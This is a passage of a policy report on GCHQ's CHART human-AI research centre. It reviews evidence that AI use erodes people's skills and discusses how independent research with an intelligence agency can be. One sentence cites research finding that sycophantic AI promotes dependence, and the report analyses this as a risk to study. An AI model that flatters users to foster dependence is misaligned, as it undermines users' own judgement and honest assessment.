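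Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make ordinary effort feel slow, and that people who don't struggle with a problem never learn what they can do. They also worry that the effects could build up over months or years. The experiments can't show this, because each took about 15 minutes and tested people immediately. The people without AI had also just practised on more problems by themselves, so the AI group may have missed some practice without losing any skill. The clearest lesson for an agency is that if a translation model goes offline during a crisis, the linguists who have been copying from it may do worse for the next hour than colleagues who never had it.

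Fan describes a 2025 experiment by Barcaui with 120 people, in which those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. But in a study of 211 people, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. The gains were mainly among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had asked it to write text lost their gains once they could no longer use it.

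### Who relies on AI most

An average can hide the people who are learning least. In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), 132 graduates used logical clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone for eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without optional AI, then alone again. The AI was always right, and it revealed the position of one object to some people and the positions of three to others. People who solved a puzzle lost a fifth of a point for each time they had asked the AI for help.

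People who asked AI for help on more than 40 per cent of the puzzles later placed an average of 4.15 of the six objects correctly, compared with 4.99 for similar people who hadn't used AI. They also took longer, averaging 116 seconds per puzzle compared with 78. Light users did about as well as similar people without AI. The researchers matched people on their scores in the first eight minutes, but heavy users may still have been less motivated.

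The AI that revealed three positions made no clear difference to average performance afterwards, but it widened the gap between stronger and weaker participants. The weaker half asked for help on 37 per cent of puzzles and the stronger half on 22 per cent. Afterwards, the weaker half placed 2.63 objects correctly per minute, compared with 3.36 for weaker participants who never had AI. The weaker half were also slightly more likely than the stronger half to believe they had found a strategy. A manager whose trainees show the same average score before and after getting a model should still check whether the weakest have fallen behind.

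The AI that revealed one position was a poor tool, and people rated it as less helpful. They still used it on 22 per cent of puzzles, even though doing so lost them points, and they seemed to learn less than people without AI. This last result was significant only at the 10 per cent level, a weaker standard than usual.

### Programmers learning something new

The best experiment on professionals learning with AI comes from Anthropic. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested software engineers on Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. The 52 engineers were mainly junior, had at least a year's experience with Python and had never used Trio (DevClass, 2026). They all did two coding tasks, half with access to an AI assistant, and then took a 14-question quiz.

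Anthropic reports that the engineers with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and those without it 67 per cent, so the AI users learned less. They finished the tasks in about 23 minutes instead of 25, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

The largest gap was on debugging, or finding out why code doesn't work. This is worrying because engineers need that skill when an AI writes bad code. An intelligence trainee could have similar trouble if she learned a dialect by reading a model's translations. She might recognise many of the words but be unable to explain why a translation is wrong.

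The study tested only 52 people on one library, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger than 17 points. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it doesn't show whether the AI users would have caught up after a month of using Trio. It measured learning and didn't test whether senior engineers forget what they already know.

### Experienced doctors

A study of Polish doctors is the best-known evidence that professionals can lose an existing skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines colonoscopies, in which doctors use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. The centres used it on some days and not on others.

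The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients they examined without AI after the system arrived.

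Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been more rushed, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for factors such as age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between the patients probably remained. She also notes that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find.

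A change in patients or workload is more plausible because, even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, compared with 28.4 per cent before they had it. If AI helps doctors and nothing else had changed, the rate should have risen. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the doctors' own detection got worse and the AI only partly made up for it.

This could mislead anyone who tests AI after staff have started using it. A trial that began after the system arrived would have found a rate of 25.3 per cent with AI and 22.4 per cent without it, an apparent gain of 2.9 points, but the rate with AI was 3.1 points lower than in the earlier period. CHART should therefore measure how well analysts work before they get a new tool, because their unaided work afterwards may no longer be a fair baseline.

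A Norwegian trial found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
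| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than before. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may therefore be temporary. The experienced Norwegians also got no clear benefit from the AI, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

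The trial has weaknesses too. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase, and all seven were gaining experience over the trial's two years or so, which could have hidden some loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. So experienced staff might lose some of their skill within months, but nobody has shown this convincingly.

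### Why people may not notice

People are poor judges of how well they have done with AI. *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) describes two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues. In the first, 246 people used ChatGPT on 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. They got about 13 right, roughly three more than an earlier group without AI, but thought they had got 17.

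That experiment had no control group of its own, and people may not have tried hard to judge their scores. The second experiment, with 452 people, addressed both problems by comparing a group that used AI with one that didn't, and by paying a bonus to anyone who estimated their score correctly. The AI group still did better and overestimated its results. Without AI, the weakest people overestimated themselves most, whereas with AI, strong and weak people overestimated themselves by similar amounts. In the first experiment, people who knew more about AI were more confident but judged their scores less accurately.

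A smooth answer may remove the feeling of difficulty that normally makes people check their work, according to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026). The finished work also doesn't show whether a person's own skills have declined. Suppose an analyst could correctly sort 80 of 100 reports on her own when she first got a model that sorted 90. Three years later she can sort only 70, but the latest model sorts 97 and she accepts nearly all its answers. Her results have risen from about 90 to about 97, so she and her manager will both think she has improved. They would have to test her without the model to see that her own sorting has got worse.

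People may judge their unaided ability more accurately than their work with AI. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question final test. On average they slightly underestimated themselves, whether or not they had used AI. An agency could ask analysts how well they think they would do without AI, but it should still test them, because a short experiment can't show whether people notice a decline that takes years.

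### Junior analysts and their mentors

In intelligence work, the first skills to suffer could be those that juniors learn from senior colleagues. Suppose a trainee writes that a shipment of engines is "highly likely" to be for drones. Her mentor asks what else it could be for, and she realises she never considered farm machinery. If a model writes the draft and mentions farm machinery, the assessment is better, but the mentor may have nothing to correct, so the trainee may not learn to ask what else the engines could be for.

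Some people in US intelligence also worry that AI will push analysts towards the same mainstream interpretation, much as the master's students who used language models gave matching answers in the earlier security experiment. It might then be harder for an analyst with an unusual theory to be heard.

Nobody appears to have measured either effect among intelligence analysts, but there are some early signs from other workplaces. Fan cites studies that found that junior hiring fell at companies that adopted AI, and economic models in which automating entry-level tasks stops juniors from learning skills on the job. An agency that hires fewer juniors could be short of senior analysts ten years later, even if AI never harmed anyone's skills.

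One set of proposals from within US intelligence would have analysts label what AI contributed, record their prompts, and use several models alongside human judgement. Analysts would also keep formal challenges and dissent in the process, learn about AI's weaknesses, and review cases where AI led to mistakes. Labels would help mentors most, because they could then see which reasoning was the trainee's own and ask her about the rest. Formal challenges would give her practice at arguing, provided she didn't get her objections from a model. Learning about AI's weaknesses is useful, but it doesn't build other skills, such as understanding a dialect.

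CHART could test the effect on mentoring fairly cheaply by randomly assigning trainees to write first drafts with or without a model and counting the questions their mentors ask. After six months, every trainee could write an assessment alone, and assessors who don't know which trainees had used the model could score these assessments.

### Should an AI tool seem human?

Whether a tool talks like a colleague might also affect how much people depend on it. A model can have a name, write "I think" and ask how the analyst's morning went, or it can return only a translation and a list of words whose translation is uncertain.

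An AI's human manner might encourage people to trust it with tasks it does badly. But INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?* suggests that people may trust AI less when it seems to have more agency. Both effects are possible, since an analyst might like a chatty translation tool and still be uneasy about an agent that seems to have plans of its own.

Agreeableness is a separate problem from seeming human, since a model can flatter its user without seeming very human. Liu and colleagues cite 2025 research by Cheng and colleagues, which found that sycophantic AI promotes dependence. Researchers who compare a warm, flattering assistant with a cold, critical one can't tell whether the warmth or the flattery made the difference.

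CHART could give analysts the same translations, some of them wrong, from a tool with either a human manner or a plain one. It could also independently vary whether the tool praised the analysts' ideas. The researchers would count how many right and wrong translations the analysts accepted, then test the analysts a month later without the tool. Until someone runs this experiment with analysts, a plain style is the safer choice for an agency, because the agency loses little by using it if a human manner turns out to be harmless.

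### Ways to protect skills

The most promising remedy is to have AI teach people instead of doing their work. Fan describes a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Ordinary access to GPT-4 improved their practice scores by 48 per cent but lowered their later exam scores by 17 per cent. A version that gave hints instead of solutions improved practice scores by 127 per cent. Those students did about as well in the exam as students without AI, so the trial detected no harm from the hints, but no improvement in mathematical skill either.

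Hints can also be too hard for beginners to use. In a 2026 trial of 329 students by Alsaiari and colleagues, the odds of revising their work were about three times as high for those who got direct feedback as for those who got only questions to reflect on. Combining the two worked best. A tutor for trainee linguists might therefore point to the sentence with the mistake, ask what the verb means, and give the answer if the trainee is still stuck.

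AI can also assess a person's own attempt. In a trial of 968 people, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had participants practise empathic conversation while an AI evaluated and guided them. Their skills improved by almost one standard deviation, a large effect. Intelligence trainees could write their own assessment and then ask a model which explanation they had missed. The mentor would still have a draft that showed how the trainee thinks.

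People can also practise by attempting a task before seeing the AI's answer. Doing this for every message would be too slow, but a trainee who tried ten a day at six minutes each would spend only an hour on it, and she could choose the kinds of message she finds hardest. This seems worthwhile for a trainee, though perhaps not for someone who has translated the same dialect for 20 years.

Regular practice without AI may be enough for senior staff to keep their skills. The Polish study gives some reason to doubt this, because the doctors' detection rate fell even though they still did 47 per cent of their colonoscopies without AI after it arrived. If AI was the cause, working without it about half the time wasn't enough to prevent the fall. Practice might work better if people found out what they had missed, which the doctors usually couldn't do.

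Feedback that reminds people to think about their own thinking could help too. *Designing Against Deskilling* found that it reduced how much people left to an AI assistant, but didn't make their predictions of their own scores more accurate.

An agency can't tell whether any remedy works unless it tests people without the AI. A test of 40 messages is too short to judge one person, because someone who usually gets 80 per cent right could easily score 74 one month and 86 the next. With 50 linguists, the chance variation mostly cancels out, so a real fall of 6 points in the average would be fairly easy to detect. CHART could give a new tool to a random half of the teams and make the others wait six months, testing everyone at the start and end of that period. Both halves would have the same busy periods, so workload couldn't explain a difference between them the way it might in the Polish study.

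### Are all skills worth keeping?

Some skills aren't worth the time it takes to keep them. If 50 analysts each spend two hours a week practising a skill by hand, the agency loses 100 hours a week, or the work of nearly three full-time staff. Few people would want analysts to spend that time on long division, and some of today's skills may soon seem just as outdated.

Liu and colleagues reply that a skill can matter even when a machine is better at it, because people need it to learn harder things. A student who never learns fractions will struggle with algebra. Analysts may likewise need practice summarising raw reports to learn more advanced work.

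People already give AI much of their demanding work, so the argument that it will free analysts for more of that work, as earlier machines did, is now less convincing. Fan cites a set of about 575,000 student conversations with Claude in which students most often handed over creating and analysing, and did more of the simpler kinds of thinking themselves.

An agency could decide which skills to protect by asking, for each one, what would happen if nobody had it. A model or a style guide would solve the problem if nobody could format a footnote. But if nobody could read a dialect, the agency would have no independent way to check a translation or to carry on after an attack on its systems, and it would need years to train a replacement. In a group of 50 analysts, eight linguists who practise every day might protect that skill better than all 50 practising for two hours a week, as long as the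 other 42 know when to ask the linguists.

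## How independent can research with GCHQ be?

Researchers can work with GCHQ and still choose their own methods and reach their own conclusions. The agency will probably have more influence over which questions they study and which results they can publish. It often has good security reasons to keep a result secret, but outsiders can't easily tell when the reasons are good.

### What GCHQ can give and restrict

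GCHQ can offer researchers money, real problems and access to working analysts. Access is the hardest of these to get elsewhere. A psychologist can invent a translation task and recruit students to do it, but she can't tell whether it resembles what analysts do unless she has seen them at work.

In return, the agency can restrict what data she shares, who works with her and what she publishes, including what she says about failures. The Manchester fellowships that are probably connected to CHART already require security clearance, and a government sponsor has to approve journal articles.

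These restrictions can distort the published evidence even if everyone acts honestly. Suppose CHART finds that analysts miss half the threats that a certain tool labels harmless. Other organisations using the tool would want to know this, but so would an opponent, who could then try to get threats labelled harmless. A finding that the tool helps analysts would be much less useful to an opponent, so bad results are more likely than good ones to stay secret.

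For example, researchers might run five trials of a tool that has no real effect, and chance might change the analysts' scores by −6, −2, 0, +3 and +5 points, an average of zero. If GCHQ cleared only the two trials with gains for publication, both articles could be accurate, but together they would mislead readers by showing an average improvement of 4 points.

Clearance also limits who can take part. It usually requires several years of UK residence, which rules out many overseas researchers. Universities are also under pressure to be more careful about foreign partners. In September 2026 MI5 warned them that research funded through a Chinese body, CGTRI, could assist Chinese espionage, according to IBTimes UK's *MI5 Issues Rare Public Alert* (2026). Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, quoted by Woollacott in *UK AI research is under threat from hostile nations*, want academics to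 see security as "essential to high-quality research".

There is a case for keeping some of this research secret, since an opponent who knew how analysts check an AI's work could design tricks to get past them. But secrecy also means fewer people can find a study's mistakes. Researchers whose jobs depend on clearance may also hesitate to criticise the agency they work with.

### Earlier partnerships

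UK intelligence and defence bodies have worked with outside researchers in several ways, and some leave the researchers much freer than others.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the questions | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CETaS study of AI-enriched intelligence | GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation commissioned it | The commissioners set the subject | CETaS, under the researchers' names |
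| Defence Centre for AI Research | A defence laboratory and the Turing Institute set it up together | Defence needs shape the topics | Unclear |
| Heilbronn Institute (mathematics) | Mainly GCHQ | Fellows for half their time, GCHQ for the other half | Fellows publish their own half |
| Academic Centres of Excellence (cyber security) | Mostly ordinary research funders | University researchers | University researchers |
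| NCSC research problem book | Depends on who takes up a problem | The NCSC lists problems and researchers pick from them | The researchers, unless their funder objects |

The CETaS study is the precedent closest to CHART's subject. Hughes and colleagues published it under their own names, so their reputations depend on its quality. GCHQ's director and the chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee called it "welcome" and "groundbreaking" in their foreword, which suggests that the findings didn't trouble them much. Using a fictional AI system in the exercise probably made the work easier to publish, but it also meant that the exercise couldn't publicly expose failures in a real GCHQ system. Readers of the earlier RUSI review know that its researchers left out some material, but they don't know what it was.

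The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research arm, set up the Defence Centre for AI Research with the Turing Institute in 2022. Its topics included wargaming, managing many sensors at once and AI ethics, and it planned to start with five to eight academic posts, according to ITPro's *Government launches Defence Centre for AI Research*. Dstl has also published on CHART's subject, including *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a short guide for general readers. But a defence body can publish general advice more easily than the error rates of its own systems.

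The Heilbronn Institute, GCHQ's long-standing partnership with the University of Bristol, divides its fellows' time between their own mathematics and work for the agency. This protects academic freedom fairly well because other mathematicians can check a published proof line by line, whoever paid for it. CHART could divide its researchers' time the same way, but readers can't check an experiment on analysts from the article alone, because they have to trust that the researchers reported all the data.

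GCHQ has less control over the Academic Centres of Excellence in cyber security, because the scheme recognises research groups that already exist and most of their work doesn't depend on GCHQ's permission. The first call for universities to become centres came in late 2011, according to the NCSC's *2020 ACE CSR brochure* (2020).

The NCSC's problem book, a public list of questions it wants researchers to study, gives them even more freedom. The NCSC added a chapter on AI in October 2026. A university team could take a problem from the list, pay for the work with an ordinary research grant and publish the answer without asking GCHQ, but it would not get access to analysts. CHART could publish a similar list for its five priorities, so that outside teams could study the same questions and perhaps contradict its results.

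### The Turing Institute's turn towards defence

The Turing Institute, a national research institute and one of CHART's partners, may not be a strong outside check on the centre. Since 2025 the government has pushed the institute towards defence and security, over the objections of some of its staff.

In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told the Alan Turing Institute to "prioritise its defence, national security and sovereign capabilities", according to Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute* (2025). He also threatened to withdraw its government funding, which the BBC's *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus* put at £100 million. In August, staff complained to the Charity Commission and warned that the institute could collapse. They also accused its leaders of a culture of "retaliation".

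Doug Gurr, the institute's chair, replied that it would "step up at a time of national need", but that defence should not be its "sole focus". He and the chief executive, Jean Innes, called protecting the country "our duty", according to The Stack's *Turing Institute lines up with UK gov's defence, security and sovereignty AI*. They promised to continue work on health and the environment where it suited the government and private donors. The whistleblowers, who spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs, told the BBC this response was "performative".

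The government argued that the institute was doing too many things. Lord Vallance, a minister, told Parliament in September that it needed to move from "a broad portfolio of projects toward a more focused model", according to Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025). An opinion article in UnHerd (2025) went further, arguing that the institute had done little for AI in the UK and that the complaints came from people whose projects it had cut. People who may lose their jobs have a reason to complain, but they may also know the most about what is going wrong.

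The policy continued after the people who had argued over it left. Innes announced her resignation on 4 September 2025 and Kyle lost the post in a reshuffle that month, according to Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025). Think Digital Partners' *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities* (2025) reported that by October the institute had asked Blythe Crawford, a former Royal Air Force air commodore, to advise its board on supporting defence and intelligence.

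In April 2026 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) published the results of an independent review of the Alan Turing Institute. The reviewers praised the institute's science but found its strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". They wanted it to have a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core, according to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. They also recommended "reinstating external scientific advice and scrutiny", which implies that the institute had lost some of it.

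George Williamson, who became the institute's head in 2026, used to run the government unit that builds gadgets for the UK's spy agencies. In October he said the institute's main focus would be national resilience, including spotting disinformation backed by foreign states, according to *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026). On 30 November, a week after the CHART announcement, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that a review had found "positive progress".

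This dispute was about the institute's research priorities rather than its findings. Even so, researchers who have seen a minister threaten an institute's funding over its priorities may be more cautious about publishing results that embarrass the government. The Turing's new focus makes it a more useful partner for CHART but a weaker check on it.

### Objections to university work for intelligence agencies

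The Turing dispute shows that security funding can push out other research. Some people also object to the security work itself. In 2024 student protesters camped at the University of Manchester and demanded that it end its partnership with BAE Systems, an arms company. GCHQ doesn't sell weapons, but it shares intelligence with armed forces, so students could make a similar objection to CHART.

Civil liberties groups worry more about surveillance. If the law has the gaps that Privacy International describes, research that helps analysts work faster with AI could lead to more intrusion before Parliament closes those gaps. Studying trust and human control doesn't remove this problem, because an analyst can use a system well even when it searches too many people's messages.

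GCHQ answered in 2021 that it couldn't solve its problems alone. More recently, in BCS's *Securing the age of AI*, GCHQ said the government was paying for fundamental research with universities, industry and civil society. Supporters could add that the agencies will use AI whether or not universities help, and that without outside researchers they would know less about how it fails. This is a good argument for CHART only if its researchers can report the failures they find, and it is less convincing to someone who thinks the surveillance itself is wrong.

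Early coverage of CHART, such as Telecompaper's *GCHQ, Greater Manchester universities launch human-AI research centre*, mostly repeated the announcement. Staff and students have had only about two weeks to react, and much of what they might object to, including the publication rules, isn't public yet.

### Do findings from volunteers apply to analysts?

Secrecy also creates a scientific problem, because the material used in experiments on trained analysts may be secret and outside teams cannot repeat the work. Researchers can publish experiments on students or online volunteers in full, and other teams can repeat them, but these are less relevant because the results may not hold for analysts.

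The difference could reverse a result. Synergy is more likely when people are better than the AI at a task. Volunteers who know nothing about shipping might therefore do worse with a model than the model would alone, while analysts who have followed the same companies for years might do better with it than it would alone. An agency that relied on the volunteers' results could take a useful tool away from its analysts.

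Analysts and volunteers also work under different pressures. Accepting a wrong answer may lose a volunteer a few pence, but it could damage an analyst's career or an investigation. An analyst may also be unusually careful in a study her employer is paying for, especially if she thinks her manager will see the results.

CHART could measure these differences by planting the same kinds of AI error in three versions of one experiment. The results here are invented.

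| Who takes part | Material | Wrong AI answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | Invented reports | 40% |
| Analysts | The same invented reports | 25% |
| Analysts | Real closed cases | 35% |

It is partly luck that the volunteers' 40 per cent is close to the figure that matters, the analysts' 35 per cent on real reports. Analysts accept wrong answers at a rate 15 points lower than volunteers on the same reports, but their rate rises by 10 points when the reports are real. A team that saw only the first and last rows would miss both differences, and might wrongly assume that a remedy that works on volunteers would work equally well on analysts.

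Outsiders could repeat the first version exactly and try the second with other professionals, such as fraud investigators at a bank. GCHQ would have to keep the real cases secret, but it might be able to release the 35 per cent figure. Readers would have to trust that figure, though they could see how the researchers had measured it.

Realistic simulations could narrow the gap. Researchers on the University of Portsmouth's project on human-AI teams plan to design "immersive" simulations with the people who will use the findings, according to CREST's *Responsible AI in Security and Elicitation (RAISE)*. The project has no results yet. Such simulations could reproduce the time pressure and conflicting evidence of an investigation without revealing a real one. But designing them takes analysts' time, and an analyst who helps design one can't fairly take part in it.

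### How outsiders could check CHART's independence

A statement that CHART is independent wouldn't tell outsiders much. The partners could do several things that people without clearance would be able to check:

- Publish the agreement between GCHQ and the universities, leaving out secret details. It should set out who pays, who chooses the questions, on what grounds GCHQ can block an article and how long it has to decide.
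- Register each study before it starts, with the number of participants and the main measure, so that researchers can't quietly change the question once they know the answer. For a secret study, a cleared scientist outside the partnership could hold the plan, and the public register could show only a number and a date.
- Give researchers a right to publish negative results in some form. "Explanations did not help 60 analysts catch more errors" would be useful to other researchers even without the name of the tool or any of the cases.
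- Report each year how many studies CHART has finished, published, delayed and withheld, and how many in each group had unfavourable results.
- Release the invented reports, the scoring rules and the anonymous data from unclassified experiments, so that other teams can repeat them.
- Appoint scientific advisers whom neither GCHQ nor the universities employ, and let them publish an annual opinion.

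The yearly count would take little work and could show whether the published results were skewed. If CHART published eight of its ten favourable results and one of its ten unfavourable ones, readers would know not to trust the published results as a whole, even if GCHQ had a sound reason for every refusal. A right to publish would be worth less without the count, because GCHQ could still block an article on security grounds and outsiders would not know the study existed.

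GCHQ might object that even a count could reveal how much it is spending on a problem. It could reduce that risk by reporting totals for the whole centre instead of for each priority. Checking the reasons for secrecy is harder, but outsiders with security clearance could do it, much as IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel has helped to inspect GCHQ.
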